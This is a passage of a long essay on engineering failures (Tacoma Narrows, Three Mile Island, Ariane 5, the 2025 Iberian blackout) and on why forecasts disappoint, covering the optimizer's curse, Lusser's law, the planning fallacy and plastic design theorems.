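Flexible decks had proved dangerous long before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed. In *Galloping Gertie*, Fuller and Zollman list ten suspension bridges that collapsed between 1818 and 1889, several of them destroyed by wind or other oscillating forces. Engineers then turned to heavy, stiff bridges, which the wind hardly moved. After fifty years without a major collapse, the leading designers blamed the old failures on heavy traffic and bad workmanship, and they were making decks light and narrow again. Four months after the Tacoma collapse, the engineering professor J. K. Finch reviewed the old failures in a trade journal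 and concluded that his profession had forgotten them.

The effect was in the historical record, but Moisseiff's model omitted it. Moisseiff said that he was "completely at a loss to explain the collapse". Engineers who have studied Eldridge's original design think that a bridge built to it would still be standing.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

The people who designed and licensed American reactors in the 1970s worried most about a large cooling pipe breaking. They predicted that automatic pumps would then flood the reactor and keep its core covered. President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, found that this concern had drawn attention away from small leaks, which develop slowly and require much more from the operators.

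At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but valves that should have been open were closed, so no water got through for the first eight minutes. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to release it, and the reactor shut itself down. The plant could have coped with all of this, but the relief valve stuck open when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

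The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but the light showed only whether the valve had an electrical signal to open.

The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core. They judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, because a full pressurizer normally means a full reactor. The open relief valve was at the top of that tank, so water surged up into it while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so when they saw the high level, they cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically and would have saved the core. About half of the core melted, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactivity.

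The designers knew that valves stick, so the stuck valve was an ordinary component failure. They had not anticipated that a leak at that spot would make an emptying reactor look full.

A relief valve had stuck open in much the same way eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the emergency pumps. But the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, they closed off the leak after about twenty minutes, and the core was undamaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in an internal memo that the same events at full power could uncover the core. The engineer urged the company to send its customers clear instructions, but the operators at Three Mile Island never received any.

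### Ariane 5 flight 501, 1996

Ariane 5 was a new and more powerful European rocket, but its designers reused Ariane 4's inertial reference system, including its software. This system measures which way a rocket is pointing and how it is moving. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that the rocket behaved normally for the first 36 seconds of its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The inquiry board's report, *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), describes how it then veered off its path at a height of about 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded.

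One routine in the software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit to a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The programmers knew that such conversions could fail and protected four of the seven that were at risk. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, because they reasoned that those values were either physically limited or had a large margin. This was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast, and its trajectory was missing from the unit's specification, as BTW Media points out.

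When the number grew too large, the conversion failed and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup, an identical unit running the same software, had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The failed unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles sharply to correct a deviation that had never happened. The rocket turned partly sideways to the oncoming air, and the resulting forces tore it apart.

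The routine had flown on Ariane 4 without trouble. It aligned the unit before launch, and it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off only to make it easier to restart an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown. On Ariane 5 it served no purpose after lift-off. A realistic simulation of the new trajectory with the real unit could have exposed the fault, but the engineers had tested the complete flight system with simulated outputs in place of it.

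### The Iberian blackout, 2025

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power, some for as long as 16 hours. A panel of 49 experts spent almost a year investigating the causes. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first due to excessive voltage.

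In an alternating-current grid, some power, called reactive power, flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing any work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A transmission line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded and supplies it when lightly loaded.

Spain's rules relied on conventional power stations to keep the voltage steady. Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Emergency planners also expected the danger to come from a shortage of generation, which makes the grid's frequency drop. Automatic equipment would then disconnect some customers to restore the balance between supply and demand.

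The grid began to oscillate twice in the half hour before the blackout. The operators damped the oscillations in the recommended way, by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, names this overlooked interaction between oscillations and voltage as the direct cause. He stresses that the rise in voltage was not itself unexpected, but the response to it was slow and inadequate. For example, during the oscillations staff had disconnected some of the available reactors, which absorb reactive power, and had to switch them back on by hand.

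Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the rest of the sequence almost second by second. From 12:32, several solar and wind plants reduced their output and so absorbed less reactive power, which made the voltage rise faster. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected automatically to avoid damage from the high voltage, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. That raised the voltage again. Another 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 more within the next two seconds.

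So much generation was now missing that the frequency was dropping, and the emergency plans in both countries disconnected customers as designed. Bialek notes that disconnecting them pushed the voltage even higher, because customers also absorb reactive power. By 12:33:24 the peninsula had lost its last link to the rest of Europe and the whole system had collapsed.

The same arrangements had worked on very similar days. Modern Power Systems reports that it was a typical spring day, with wind and solar output following the pattern of the days before. One difference was that only ten conventional plants, fewer than usual, were helping to control the voltage, and few of them were in the south, where the trouble started. A 2024 grid incident in south-east Europe had also been a warning of sorts, as the panel found that its root causes were remarkably similar.

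More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Some commentators instead blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion, based on simulating the grid with much more inertia, that Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe.

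### Extending a successful design

In 1977, the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published *Structural Accidents and Their Causes*, a study of famous bridge failures, including the Dee Bridge in England, whose cast-iron girders broke in 1847, the Tay Bridge in Scotland, which fell in a gale in 1879, and the Quebec and Tacoma Narrows bridges. They found that each failure followed a period of success with the same type of bridge. Designers had gradually made the type longer or lighter, until an effect that had been too small to matter determined whether the bridge stood. By then, people had often forgotten which conditions the original design method assumed.

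A bridge's own weight, or dead load, stresses it more as it gets larger. If engineers double every dimension, the weight rises eightfold but the cross-sectional area of the members rises only fourfold, so the stress from dead load doubles. A 10 per cent error in the weight might fall within the safety margin of a short bridge but can use up the margin of a very long one.

Sibly and Walker's explanation fits Ariane 5 as well as it fits bridges. The conversion had a large margin at Ariane 4's speeds but none at Ariane 5's. The explanation fits the Iberian grid more loosely, because the design hadn't grown. Instead, the mix of power plants had changed until operators were running the grid under rules suited to a different kind of grid. The explanation fits Three Mile Island least well, since the reactor was fairly ordinary for its type.

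The failures also came at regular intervals of about thirty years. The Quebec Bridge collapsed 28 years after the Tay Bridge, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed 33 years after Quebec, and several steel box-girder bridges collapsed around 1970. One generation of engineers replaces another in roughly thirty years, so perhaps each generation has to learn the limits for itself. But these are only three intervals, and a different list of famous collapses would give different ones.

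A more serious problem is that many large extensions succeed. The George Washington Bridge in New York opened in 1931 with a main span of 3,500 feet, almost twice the previous record. It had only one deck and no stiffening truss, but its great weight kept it steady, and it is still standing. We can't tell how risky extensions are from a list of those that failed unless we also know how many succeeded. Sibly and Walker do establish how a harmless omission can become fatal without anybody changing the method of design.

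### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a more pessimistic conclusion from Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people design and run them, because their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw and a failure in one part can spread to others before anyone can stop it.

He called one of these interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators can't see or can't quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, which means that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so people can't pause the process to work out what is wrong. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can wait until next week. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while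 a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

At Three Mile Island, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light were all minor faults, but together they produced a situation that the operators had never seen and that their instruments showed incorrectly. Tight coupling made this worse, because a reactor core keeps producing heat after it shuts down and the operators couldn't pause the process. On Perrow's account, adding safety devices such as the relief valve isn't a complete answer, because each device adds more parts that can interact.

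Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, though he thought they were rare. He thought most accidents come from a component failing in a way people had expected.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins disputed even Perrow's central example in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001). He argued that poor management, especially the failure to pass on information, is enough to explain the accident. This seems at least partly right. If Babcock & Wilcox had told its customers what happened at Davis-Besse, the operators would probably have recognized the leak, even though the plant was just as complex. Perrow could reply that complex systems produce many puzzling minor events, and that managers can't tell in advance which of them matter. But then it's hard to say what evidence would count against his theory, particularly as there is no agreed way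 to measure complexity or coupling before an accident.

The theory fits the Iberian blackout better than most of the other cases. Plants with different owners affected one another through the voltage, and the disconnections took less than a minute and a half. The theory hardly fits the Quebec Bridge, where Cooper knew about the extra weight for eighteen months and people could see that a chord was bent.

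### Highly optimized tolerance

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle attributed large failures to optimization. They argued that a design tuned to resist the disturbances its makers expect will do so very well, but will become unusually sensitive to the ones they don't expect. They illustrated this with a model of a forest.

The forest is a grid of squares, each either holding a tree or empty. Sparks land more often in some places than in others. If a spark hits a tree, the fire spreads to all the trees connected to it through neighbouring squares. The forester wants as much timber as possible to survive on average, and can leave squares empty as firebreaks. If trees grow at random, the forester has to keep the forest fairly sparse, because once trees fill more than about 59 per cent of the squares, nearly all of them join up and one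 spark can burn most of them. A forester who places the trees carefully can do much better. The best layouts are almost full of trees, with many firebreaks where sparks are common and very few where they are rare.

A simpler version, with invented numbers, shows the drawback. Suppose a forest is a single row of 100 trees, and the forester can build only four firebreaks. In the records, 99 per cent of fires started among the first 20 trees. The best plan is to put a firebreak after every fifth tree up to the twentieth and leave the other 80 trees as one block. A more cautious forester ignores the records and makes five blocks of 20.

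| Where fires start | Average loss, tuned forest | Average loss, even forest |
|---|---|---|
| 99% among the first 20 trees | 5.75 trees | 20 trees |
| Equally often at every tree | 65 trees | 20 trees |

As long as the records are a good guide, tuning reduces the loss by more than two thirds. But if the climate changes and fires start anywhere, the tuned forest loses more than three times as many trees as the even one.

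The emergency plans in Spain and Portugal resembled the tuned forest. They guarded against falling frequency but made a crisis of rising voltage worse. Moisseiff's bridge is another example. He removed steel that it didn't need for steady loads but that would have kept the deck from twisting. In both cases, the designers economized on something that had been providing protection nobody had accounted for.

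This gives some support to the premise that designers have already used the helpful effects they know of, because using them can also remove slack that would have absorbed a surprise. But the forester in the model knows where sparks fall and searches for the best possible layout. Few real designers optimize nearly as hard, and most add margin because they don't trust their figures. The Quebec Bridge also fits the model poorly. Its chords failed under a load that the designers fully expected, so the bridge was not well optimized even for that load.

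### Why failures are a biased sample

All five of these systems had inquiries because they failed, so the inquiries cannot show whether unanticipated features more often help or harm. Suppose that a thousand bridges have 10,000 unanticipated features between them. Of these, 9,000 do nothing, 600 make a bridge slightly weaker, 395 make one slightly stronger, and 5 bring one down. Inquiries into the five collapses will find a harmful feature every time. If instead 600 features strengthened a bridge and 395 weakened one, helpful features would outnumber harmful ones by three to two, but the inquiries would examine the same five collapses and reach the same findings.

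So we can't tell from the five cases whether unanticipated features usually make a system worse, but the cases do show how much damage a single one can do. A feature that strengthened a bridge by a few per cent would hardly make up for a collapse, even if such features were quite common.

Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in hospitals, wrote in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems always contain flaws but keep running because it takes several flaws together to cause a disaster. The inquiries into these failures found much evidence for this. Inspection records for the Quebec steelwork list more than 200 errors, which the commissioners did not think showed carelessness, given how many large pieces had to be made. They judged that none of the errors found only after the steel reached the site was serious. However, they thought that tiny irregularities where the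 pieces of the chords met had probably contributed to the collapse, and they faulted the design for requiring more accuracy than a good workshop could achieve. In Spain, many plants had protective equipment with the wrong settings, and several large generators weren't controlling the voltage as the rules required. Most of these faults were presumably also present the day before, when there was no blackout.

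If Cook is right, most flaws have no visible effect most of the time. This is consistent with the asymmetry argument, which only compares the features that harm with the ones that help. It also means that people who look for flaws after a disaster will always find some, whether or not those flaws caused it. Chord A9L, for instance, had fallen several feet in a storage yard in 1905, two years before it buckled. The Royal Commission examined the repairs and found nothing to connect them with the collapse, though the fall sounds like the obvious explanation.

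Hindsight also makes omissions look more obvious than they were. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, but gave each a different ending. Those who had read an ending rated it as more likely than those who had read none, even when he asked them to judge as if they didn't know it. Similarly, once readers of an inquiry report know that Ariane 5 exploded because of one unprotected conversion, it is hard for them to imagine how that line of code looked among all the others that worked.

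Some warnings don't depend on hindsight, though. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote his memo before Three Mile Island, and Washington State's chief engineer objected to Moisseiff's shallow girders before construction. These documents show that someone could have foreseen the problem, but not that the people in charge were foolish to disregard the warning, because we rarely hear about warnings that turned out to be wrong. If engineers object to one design in five and one in a thousand fails, most of the designs they object to will not fail.

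Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who works on industrial safety, thinks the remedy is to study ordinary success. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he points out that if something goes wrong once in 10,000 times, it goes right the other 9,999, and that safety experts examine the one and ignore the rest. He argues that success and failure both come mostly from people adjusting what they do to fit the circumstances. The Spanish grid operators followed a standard procedure when they reconnected lines to stop the oscillations, and we would have called it good work on another day.

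Studying systems that work would supply the missing half of the comparison, but it is expensive, and investigators have little reason to take such systems apart. The Quebec commissioners did examine some steelwork that had never failed. The builders had made the parts for the north half of the bridge from the same drawings as the south half, and they were lying in a storage yard. The commissioners examined these parts only because the south half had collapsed into the river, and they found that the workmanship on the lower chords was "by no means perfect".

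## Why predictions disappoint even when surprises are balanced

Forecasts can be too hopeful on average even when good and bad surprises are equally common and equally large, because of how people choose, combine or present the forecasts. So even if investigators examined every system, not just the failures, and found that most performed worse than their designers had predicted, this wouldn't necessarily show that unanticipated features do more harm than good. Weapons programmes, process plants and railways all have records of shortfalls, but those records don't support the asymmetry argument until we know how much of the shortfall comes from the forecasting.

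### Choosing the highest estimate

Imagine a company has ten pump designs, each of which would deliver 100 litres a minute. The engineers don't know this. They estimate each design's flow separately, with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 10, and the company builds the design with the highest estimate.

The highest of ten such estimates averages about 115. The pump delivers 100, so it falls short by about 15, even though the engineers are unbiased and the pump has no unanticipated features. The winning estimate would be too low only if all ten were too low, which happens about one time in a thousand.

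Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, gave this effect its name. It resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth. The disappointment grows with the number of designs:

| Designs compared | Average of the highest estimate | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 108.5 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 115.4 | 15.4 |
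| 100 | 125.1 | 25.1 |

Doubling the size of the errors would double every shortfall in the table.

The shortfall is smaller when the designs really differ, because the best one can then win without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give figures for three options. In the pump's units, three designs that truly deliver 90, 100 and 110 lead to an average shortfall of 5.4, and the company picks the best of them 73 per cent of the time. If they deliver 70, 100 and 130, the shortfall is only 0.7. (The original paper gave the equivalent of 2.2 for the first case because of a mistake in its simulation, so the curse is stronger than it first reported.)

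The remedy is to mark down high estimates before relying on them. Suppose the company knows that designs of this kind deliver 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and its engineers estimate a new one at 120. Either the design is unusually good or the error is unusually lucky. Since designs vary exactly as much as errors do, each accounts for half of the extra 20 on average, and the company should expect 110. In general,

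adjusted forecast = *m* + (estimate − *m*) × *v* / (*v* + *e*)

where *m* is the average for designs of this kind, *v* is the variance among them (the square of the standard deviation) and *e* is the variance of the errors. Here that is 100 + 20 × 100/200, or 110.

If the company picks the design with the highest estimate from ten that vary in this way, that estimate averages about 122. The adjusted forecast and the actual flow both average 111. In the earlier example, where all ten designs were equally good, *v* is zero, so the right forecast is 100 whatever the engineers estimate.

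Marking estimates down can also change which design the company should build. An estimate of 120 for an unfamiliar design, with an error of 20, becomes 104. An estimate of 112 for a well-tested design, with an error of 5, becomes 109.6, so the well-tested design is the better choice. However, the adjustment needs a reference class, and engineers building a new kind of machine may not have a good one.

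### Selection in public works

Selecting projects by their forecasts could explain a lot of the cost overruns in public works. In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) tested this with 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in Sweden's investment plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones and added random errors to create simulated forecasts. Then they picked the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs.

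The forecasts were unbiased across all 461 projects, but not across the 100 selected. When the forecast errors had a standard deviation of 30 per cent, the selected projects cost on average about 15 per cent more than forecast, and the forecasts overstated their benefits by a similar amount. With a standard deviation of 50 per cent, both figures rose to about 30 per cent. The bias also grew when competition was stiffer. When Eliasson and Fosgerau enlarged the pool to 4,610 projects and selected a tenth of them, with a standard deviation of 40 per cent, costs exceeded the forecasts by almost 40 per cent.

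Eliasson and Fosgerau cite a survey of 21 studies of real projects, in which the average overrun ranged from 0 to 50 per cent. Their simulations show that selection alone could produce overruns this large, but not that it did, because Eliasson and Fosgerau had to assume the size of the errors.

This happens whenever the forecast influences whether a project goes ahead, even without a formal contest. Planners drop many ideas after a rough, unpublished estimate, and the ideas that survive are more likely to have had an estimate that was too favorable. A government that responds to overruns by demanding a higher forecast ratio will make the bias larger, since only projects with even luckier forecasts will pass. It should still use the forecasts, because in the simulations the winners were much better on average than projects picked at random, though not as good as forecast.

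### Systems that need every part

Engineers can also have accurate figures for every part and combine them wrongly. If a missile needs all of its 1,000 parts to work, and each works 99.9 per cent of the time independently of the others, the missile works only about 37 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To make it work 99 per cent of the time, the engineers would need parts that fail only about once in 100,000 uses.

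Lusser's law, named after the German engineer Robert Lusser, is the rule that the reliability of such a system is the product of its parts' reliabilities. Høyland and Rausand (1994) tell the usual story of its origin in *A brief history of reliability*. Germany's first ten V-1 flying bombs in the Second World War all failed despite their high-quality parts, either exploding on the launch pad or coming down too early, in the English Channel. The developers then called in Lusser, a mathematician, as a consultant, and he worked out why the missiles had failed.

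Some of this is doubtful. Lusser was an aircraft designer who had helped develop the V-1. Jones (2015) reports in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* that Lusser demonstrated the law after the war, in Alabama, and that it may have come from someone else's earlier work on the missile.

A textbook passage on the website Technocrazed credits the mathematician Erich Pieruschka with helping to formulate the law, and says the engineers had first assumed that a system was as reliable as its least reliable part. When that proved too optimistic, they tried the average reliability of all the parts, which is even more optimistic. If 99 parts of a 100-part system each work 99 per cent of the time and the other works 95 per cent of the time, the first rule gives a reliability of 95 per cent and the second almost 99. The true figure is 35 per cent. Engineers who used either rule would be badly disappointed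 even if every part was exactly as reliable as they thought.

Multiplying the reliabilities of parts can also make a forecast far too pessimistic. Jones relates that Lusser announced that the Apollo programme's plan to reach the Moon would fail. NASA's own calculations used cautious component failure rates and gave a very small chance of success, so the agency came to rely less on such calculations. Apollo 11 then landed at the first attempt. If engineers assume that each of 1,000 parts fails once in 1,000 uses, and the true rate is once in 10,000, they will predict a 37 per cent chance of success when the true chance is 90 per cent. Multiplying also assumes that no part has a backup and that parts fail independently, and neither is true of most spacecraft.

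So needing every part to work doesn't by itself bias a forecast. Forecasts are too high when people don't multiply the parts' chances of working, or when they overestimate those chances.

### Delays that can't cancel out

Schedules have the same problem. Suppose a satellite needs a frame, a radio and a power supply, and the team building each part has an even chance of finishing by June. If their delays are unrelated, all three parts will be ready by June only one time in eight, so a manager who promises the customer that date will probably miss it.

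The average delay can be large too. Suppose each team takes 12 months on average, with a standard deviation of 2 months, and is as likely to be early as late. The last of three teams finishes after about 13.7 months on average, and the last of ten after about 15.1. Each team's surprises are balanced, but the project still runs late on average because teams that finish early have to wait for the last one.

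The same thing happens whenever the weakest part sets the limit. If chain links have an average strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, a chain of ten will break at about 85, because that is the average strength of the weakest link. A production line can't run faster than its slowest machine, so a forecast based on the average machine will be too high.

Weights and costs are different because they add up, so a part that is lighter than expected can offset one that is heavier. But the total will still be biased if people add the most likely figures instead of the averages. Suppose a job usually costs 10 but costs 20 one time in five, so its average cost is 12. Someone who budgets 100 for ten such jobs will spend 120 on average and stay within budget only about one time in nine.

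Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, suspects that Swedish planners' early estimates reflect the most likely cost rather than the average one. He followed the cost estimates of road and rail projects from their first appearance in a national plan until the projects were ready to build. The most common change was close to zero, but a minority of projects became so much more expensive that the average estimate rose steeply.

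These cases are closer to the asymmetry argument than the optimizer's curse is. A schedule that depends on ten teams loses more from bad surprises than it gains from good ones, and a defender of the argument could fairly say that this happens when a system depends on many things at once. But planners know that teams can be late, and if they estimate when the last team will finish, instead of a typical team, their forecast will be right on average. They can't make a similar correction for a feature that nobody has thought of.

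The calculation depends on whether the delays are related. If all three satellite teams are waiting for the same supplier, they tend to be early or late together, and the chance that all three finish by June could be nearly one half.

### Optimism and deliberate understatement

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to expect their own project to go nearly as well as it could, even when they know that similar projects took longer. They thought people do this because they base their forecasts on the details of their plan and neglect how similar projects turned out.

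Kahneman's favourite example was a team he had joined to write a school textbook. Each member wrote down how long they thought the book would take. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months, but the book took eight years. After collecting the estimates, Kahneman asked one member, an expert on school curricula, how long comparable teams had taken. The expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He had known this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was no longer than the others'.

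Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) found the same tendency in students finishing their theses. On average, the students predicted they would need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could. They took about 55, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. They had no funding to win by naming an early date, so their optimism was probably sincere. But some of the error may come from joint conditions, since a thesis also needs many things to go right.

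People who promote a large project stand to gain from a low cost estimate. Martin Wachs, who studied transport planning, interviewed people who had prepared forecasts for American public transport projects. Many told him that they had revised their figures because their superiors were unhappy with the results. This is direct evidence that some people understate costs deliberately, but we can't infer how many do, because those willing to talk about it aren't a random sample of forecasters.

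Incentives can also lead planners to leave things out without misstating any figure. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Reducing Unwelcome Surprises in Project Management* argues that many "unknown unknowns" are things nobody bothered to find out. Planners don't want to spend money investigating a project that may never happen, and once it is approved, they already feel late and want to start. A layer of soft ground that delays a tunnel may therefore be called unanticipated even though a few more boreholes would have revealed it.

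Researchers disagree about whether optimism or deception matters more. Bent Flyvbjerg, the best-known critic of large projects, has blamed both. According to Eliasson, his earlier papers mostly blame deliberate misrepresentation, while several later ones blame optimism. One of Flyvbjerg's arguments for deception is that honest errors would be more evenly spread around zero. In a 2002 paper, he and two colleagues also argued that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes by then. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reports that overruns have stayed high and constant for 70 years.

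The argument about honest errors fails, because Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulations produce lopsided errors from honest forecasts. The argument about learning is better but not conclusive. Selection biases the results as long as uncertain forecasts influence decisions, however experienced the forecasters are. And people who think their project is unique, as Kahneman's team seem to have done, won't learn much from other people's overruns. Eliasson and Fosgerau add that they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, since promoters may still be lying.

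Eliasson's later paper suggests that the causes may differ between stages. The Swedish Transport Administration prepares the estimates and has little reason to understate them, because its budget doesn't depend on the forecast cost of any one project. But local promoters want their own road or railway, and the government sometimes orders a project into the plan before anyone has assessed it properly. Eliasson also suggests that optimistic people are more likely to become project managers. He concludes that nobody knows how much of the overruns comes from optimism, and he thinks deliberate misrepresentation is difficult to prove. That seems right, because the student experiment shows that optimism exists without a motive to deceive, and the interviews show that deception exists, but neither measures how much optimism or deception adds to the cost of a railway.

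### A test that could separate the explanations

We could separate the effect of selection from the effects of unanticipated features by comparing estimates made before and after a commitment. Once the company in the first example has committed to one pump, new engineers could estimate its flow from scratch. Nobody will use their estimate to choose between designs, so selection won't favor overestimates, and the new estimate should average 100.

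Now suppose that unanticipated features reduce the flow by 5 on average. The finished pump delivers 95, which is 20 less than the first estimate and 5 less than the second. Selection accounts for the difference of 15 between the two estimates, and the unanticipated features account for the other 5. Marking down the original estimates for selection should also remove most of the 15.

Real results would be harder to interpret. Promoters have less reason to understate the cost after approval, so the part that disappears could come from deception as well as selection. The part that remains could come partly from sincere optimism or a badly combined schedule. It could also be too small if experienced engineers have quietly added an allowance for trouble.

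The adjustment also must not simply add the average overrun of past projects, because that would remove the average bias whatever its cause, including harm from unanticipated features. Eliasson cites studies in which overruns fell after Norway introduced outside checks on early estimates and after Britain began correcting forecasts using data from similar past projects. These results show that better forecasting helps, but they don't explain why the old forecasts were wrong.

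Eliasson and Fosgerau propose another test that needs data only from projects that went ahead. A poor project wins approval only if its forecast happens to be too favorable, while a very good one can win approval with an accurate forecast. So if selection contributes to the disappointment, the forecasts should be most exaggerated for the projects that turned out worst. They didn't run this test, and it wouldn't be decisive. Cautious forecasters who keep all their estimates close to the average will also overrate the worst projects and underrate the best, even if every project goes ahead.

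No published study seems to have run a clean version of the before-and-after test. Eliasson's 2024 paper comes closest, though it covers only cost. Swedish governments rarely cancel a project once it is in the national plan, so the early estimate affects the choice, and by the final go-ahead estimate the decision is nearly irrevocable. Estimates rose by almost 60 per cent on average between the first plan and the point when projects were ready to build. But the 276 projects that Sweden finished between 2004 and 2022 cost only 4 per cent more than their go-ahead estimates on average, with a median overrun of 1 per cent. Individual projects varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

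Selection would produce this pattern. If unanticipated features regularly made construction much more expensive than the go-ahead estimate, the average overrun after that point should have been larger than 4 per cent. But other things also changed between the two estimates. Planners enlarged some projects, and landowners and local councils could demand extras in return for cooperating. Engineers also learned what the ground was like, so some of the 60 per cent may be the cost of features missing from the first design that they found in time. Other countries may also differ. Eliasson cites an Italian study that found the opposite pattern, with large overruns during construction.

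A clean test would need a second estimate, made immediately after the commitment by engineers who had the same information as the first group but hadn't seen its estimate. It would also have to measure what the finished system could do, because a bridge can cost what its engineers predicted but carry less weight than they predicted.

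## Why some systems do better than calculated

When engineers load-test a finished bridge, they usually find it stronger than they calculated. Some spacecraft have worked ten or even fifty times as long as planned. These are the best counterexamples to the asymmetry argument. But strength calculations often leave out things that add strength, and a planned lifetime is often not a forecast, so it isn't clear how much these cases count against the argument.

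### The lower-bound theorem

Suppose a stiff platform weighing 24 tonnes hangs from three identical steel rods in a row, each of which can hold 10 tonnes. The engineer assumes that each rod carries 8 tonnes. This is probably wrong, because if the middle rod is slightly too short, it will take more than its share. But structural steel is ductile, which means it stretches a long way before it breaks. When the middle rod reaches its limit, it stretches while still holding 10 tonnes and the outer rods take 7 tonnes each, so the platform stays up even though the engineer was wrong about the load on every rod.

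With glass rods, the same mistake could bring the platform down. The middle rod would snap at 10 tonnes, and the others would snap too because each would then have to carry 12 tonnes.

The lower-bound theorem of plastic design generalizes the steel example. If some distribution of internal forces balances the load and nowhere exceeds the material's strength, a ductile structure will not collapse under that load. Caprani, in *Plastic Analysis*, quotes the Irish professor Sean de Courcy as saying that "a structure only collapses when it has exhausted all means of standing". Engineers can use any such distribution, even if the real forces are quite different. *Plastic Capacity Analysis by Hand* (Haukaas, 2024) points out that a capacity calculated this way is either correct or too low.

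The calculated capacity can be much too low. Take a beam of length *L* that carries a load *w* on every metre. To hold the load up, the beam's resistance to bending in the middle plus its resistance at the ends must come to *wL*²/8. If the ends rest loosely on their supports, they resist nothing, so a beam with bending strength *M* can carry

*w* = 8*M* / *L*²

If the builders fixed the ends firmly into strong walls, the ends can resist *M* as well, and the beam carries 16*M*/*L*². The outcome ratio would be 2 if the engineer had assumed loose ends.

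The theorem also implies that an unplanned extra part can't lower the collapse load, except through its weight. The forces could still balance with the new part carrying no load, so the old capacity remains a safe estimate. An unplanned stiff part in a ductile structure tends to serve the system's purpose, which is a real problem for the asymmetry argument's assumption that unplanned features have no particular tendency to do so.

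However, *Structural and Stress Analysis* limits the theorem to structures that yield as steel does and move too little to change the loads on them. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge didn't meet the condition about movement, because its twisting deck changed the force of the wind. The theorem also doesn't cover the Quebec Bridge's chords, because a buckling member loses strength as it bends sideways.

The "safe theorem" is more awkward to apply to stone arches. The engineer Jacques Heyman applied it to masonry by assuming, among other things, that the stones never slide against each other. *Plastic Limit Analysis*, a lecture from the Budapest university BME, includes examples where the theorem fails.

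Even for a steel bridge, the theorem covers only collapse under a given load. It doesn't cover cracks that grow slowly under millions of lorries, and it can't correct a wrong figure for the strength of the steel or the weight of the traffic. If cracks don't weaken the bridge and both figures are right, the calculated strength can err only on the safe side.

### What bridge tests find

*Bridge Testing: A Surprise Every Time* (Bakht and Jaeger, 1990) describes unexpected behaviour in steel truss bridges and in bridges whose concrete slab rests on girders. Most bridges could carry more than the usual calculations gave, but some could carry less. Bakht and Jaeger want engineers to have a catalogue of the effects that designers normally leave out, because some bridges' behaviour is so misleading that engineers can understand it only through a field test.

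A bridge can be stronger than calculated because its slab sticks to the girders. Two loose planks, one on top of the other, bend separately. Glued together, they form a single beam of twice the depth, which is twice as strong as the loose pair. Designers who want this effect in a bridge weld connectors to the girders. *Identification of Composite Action Through Truck Load Testing* describes two large American studies that found that slab and girder partly act together even without connectors, mainly because of a chemical bond between them. The earlier study concluded that engineers should treat this as a bonus, since it is hard to quantify and they can't be sure of it.

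A system may exceed its calculated performance by only a little. When engineers loaded a three-span girder bridge with a trailer and concrete barriers, it yielded at a load about 7 per cent higher than predicted, because of the slab and the kerbs.

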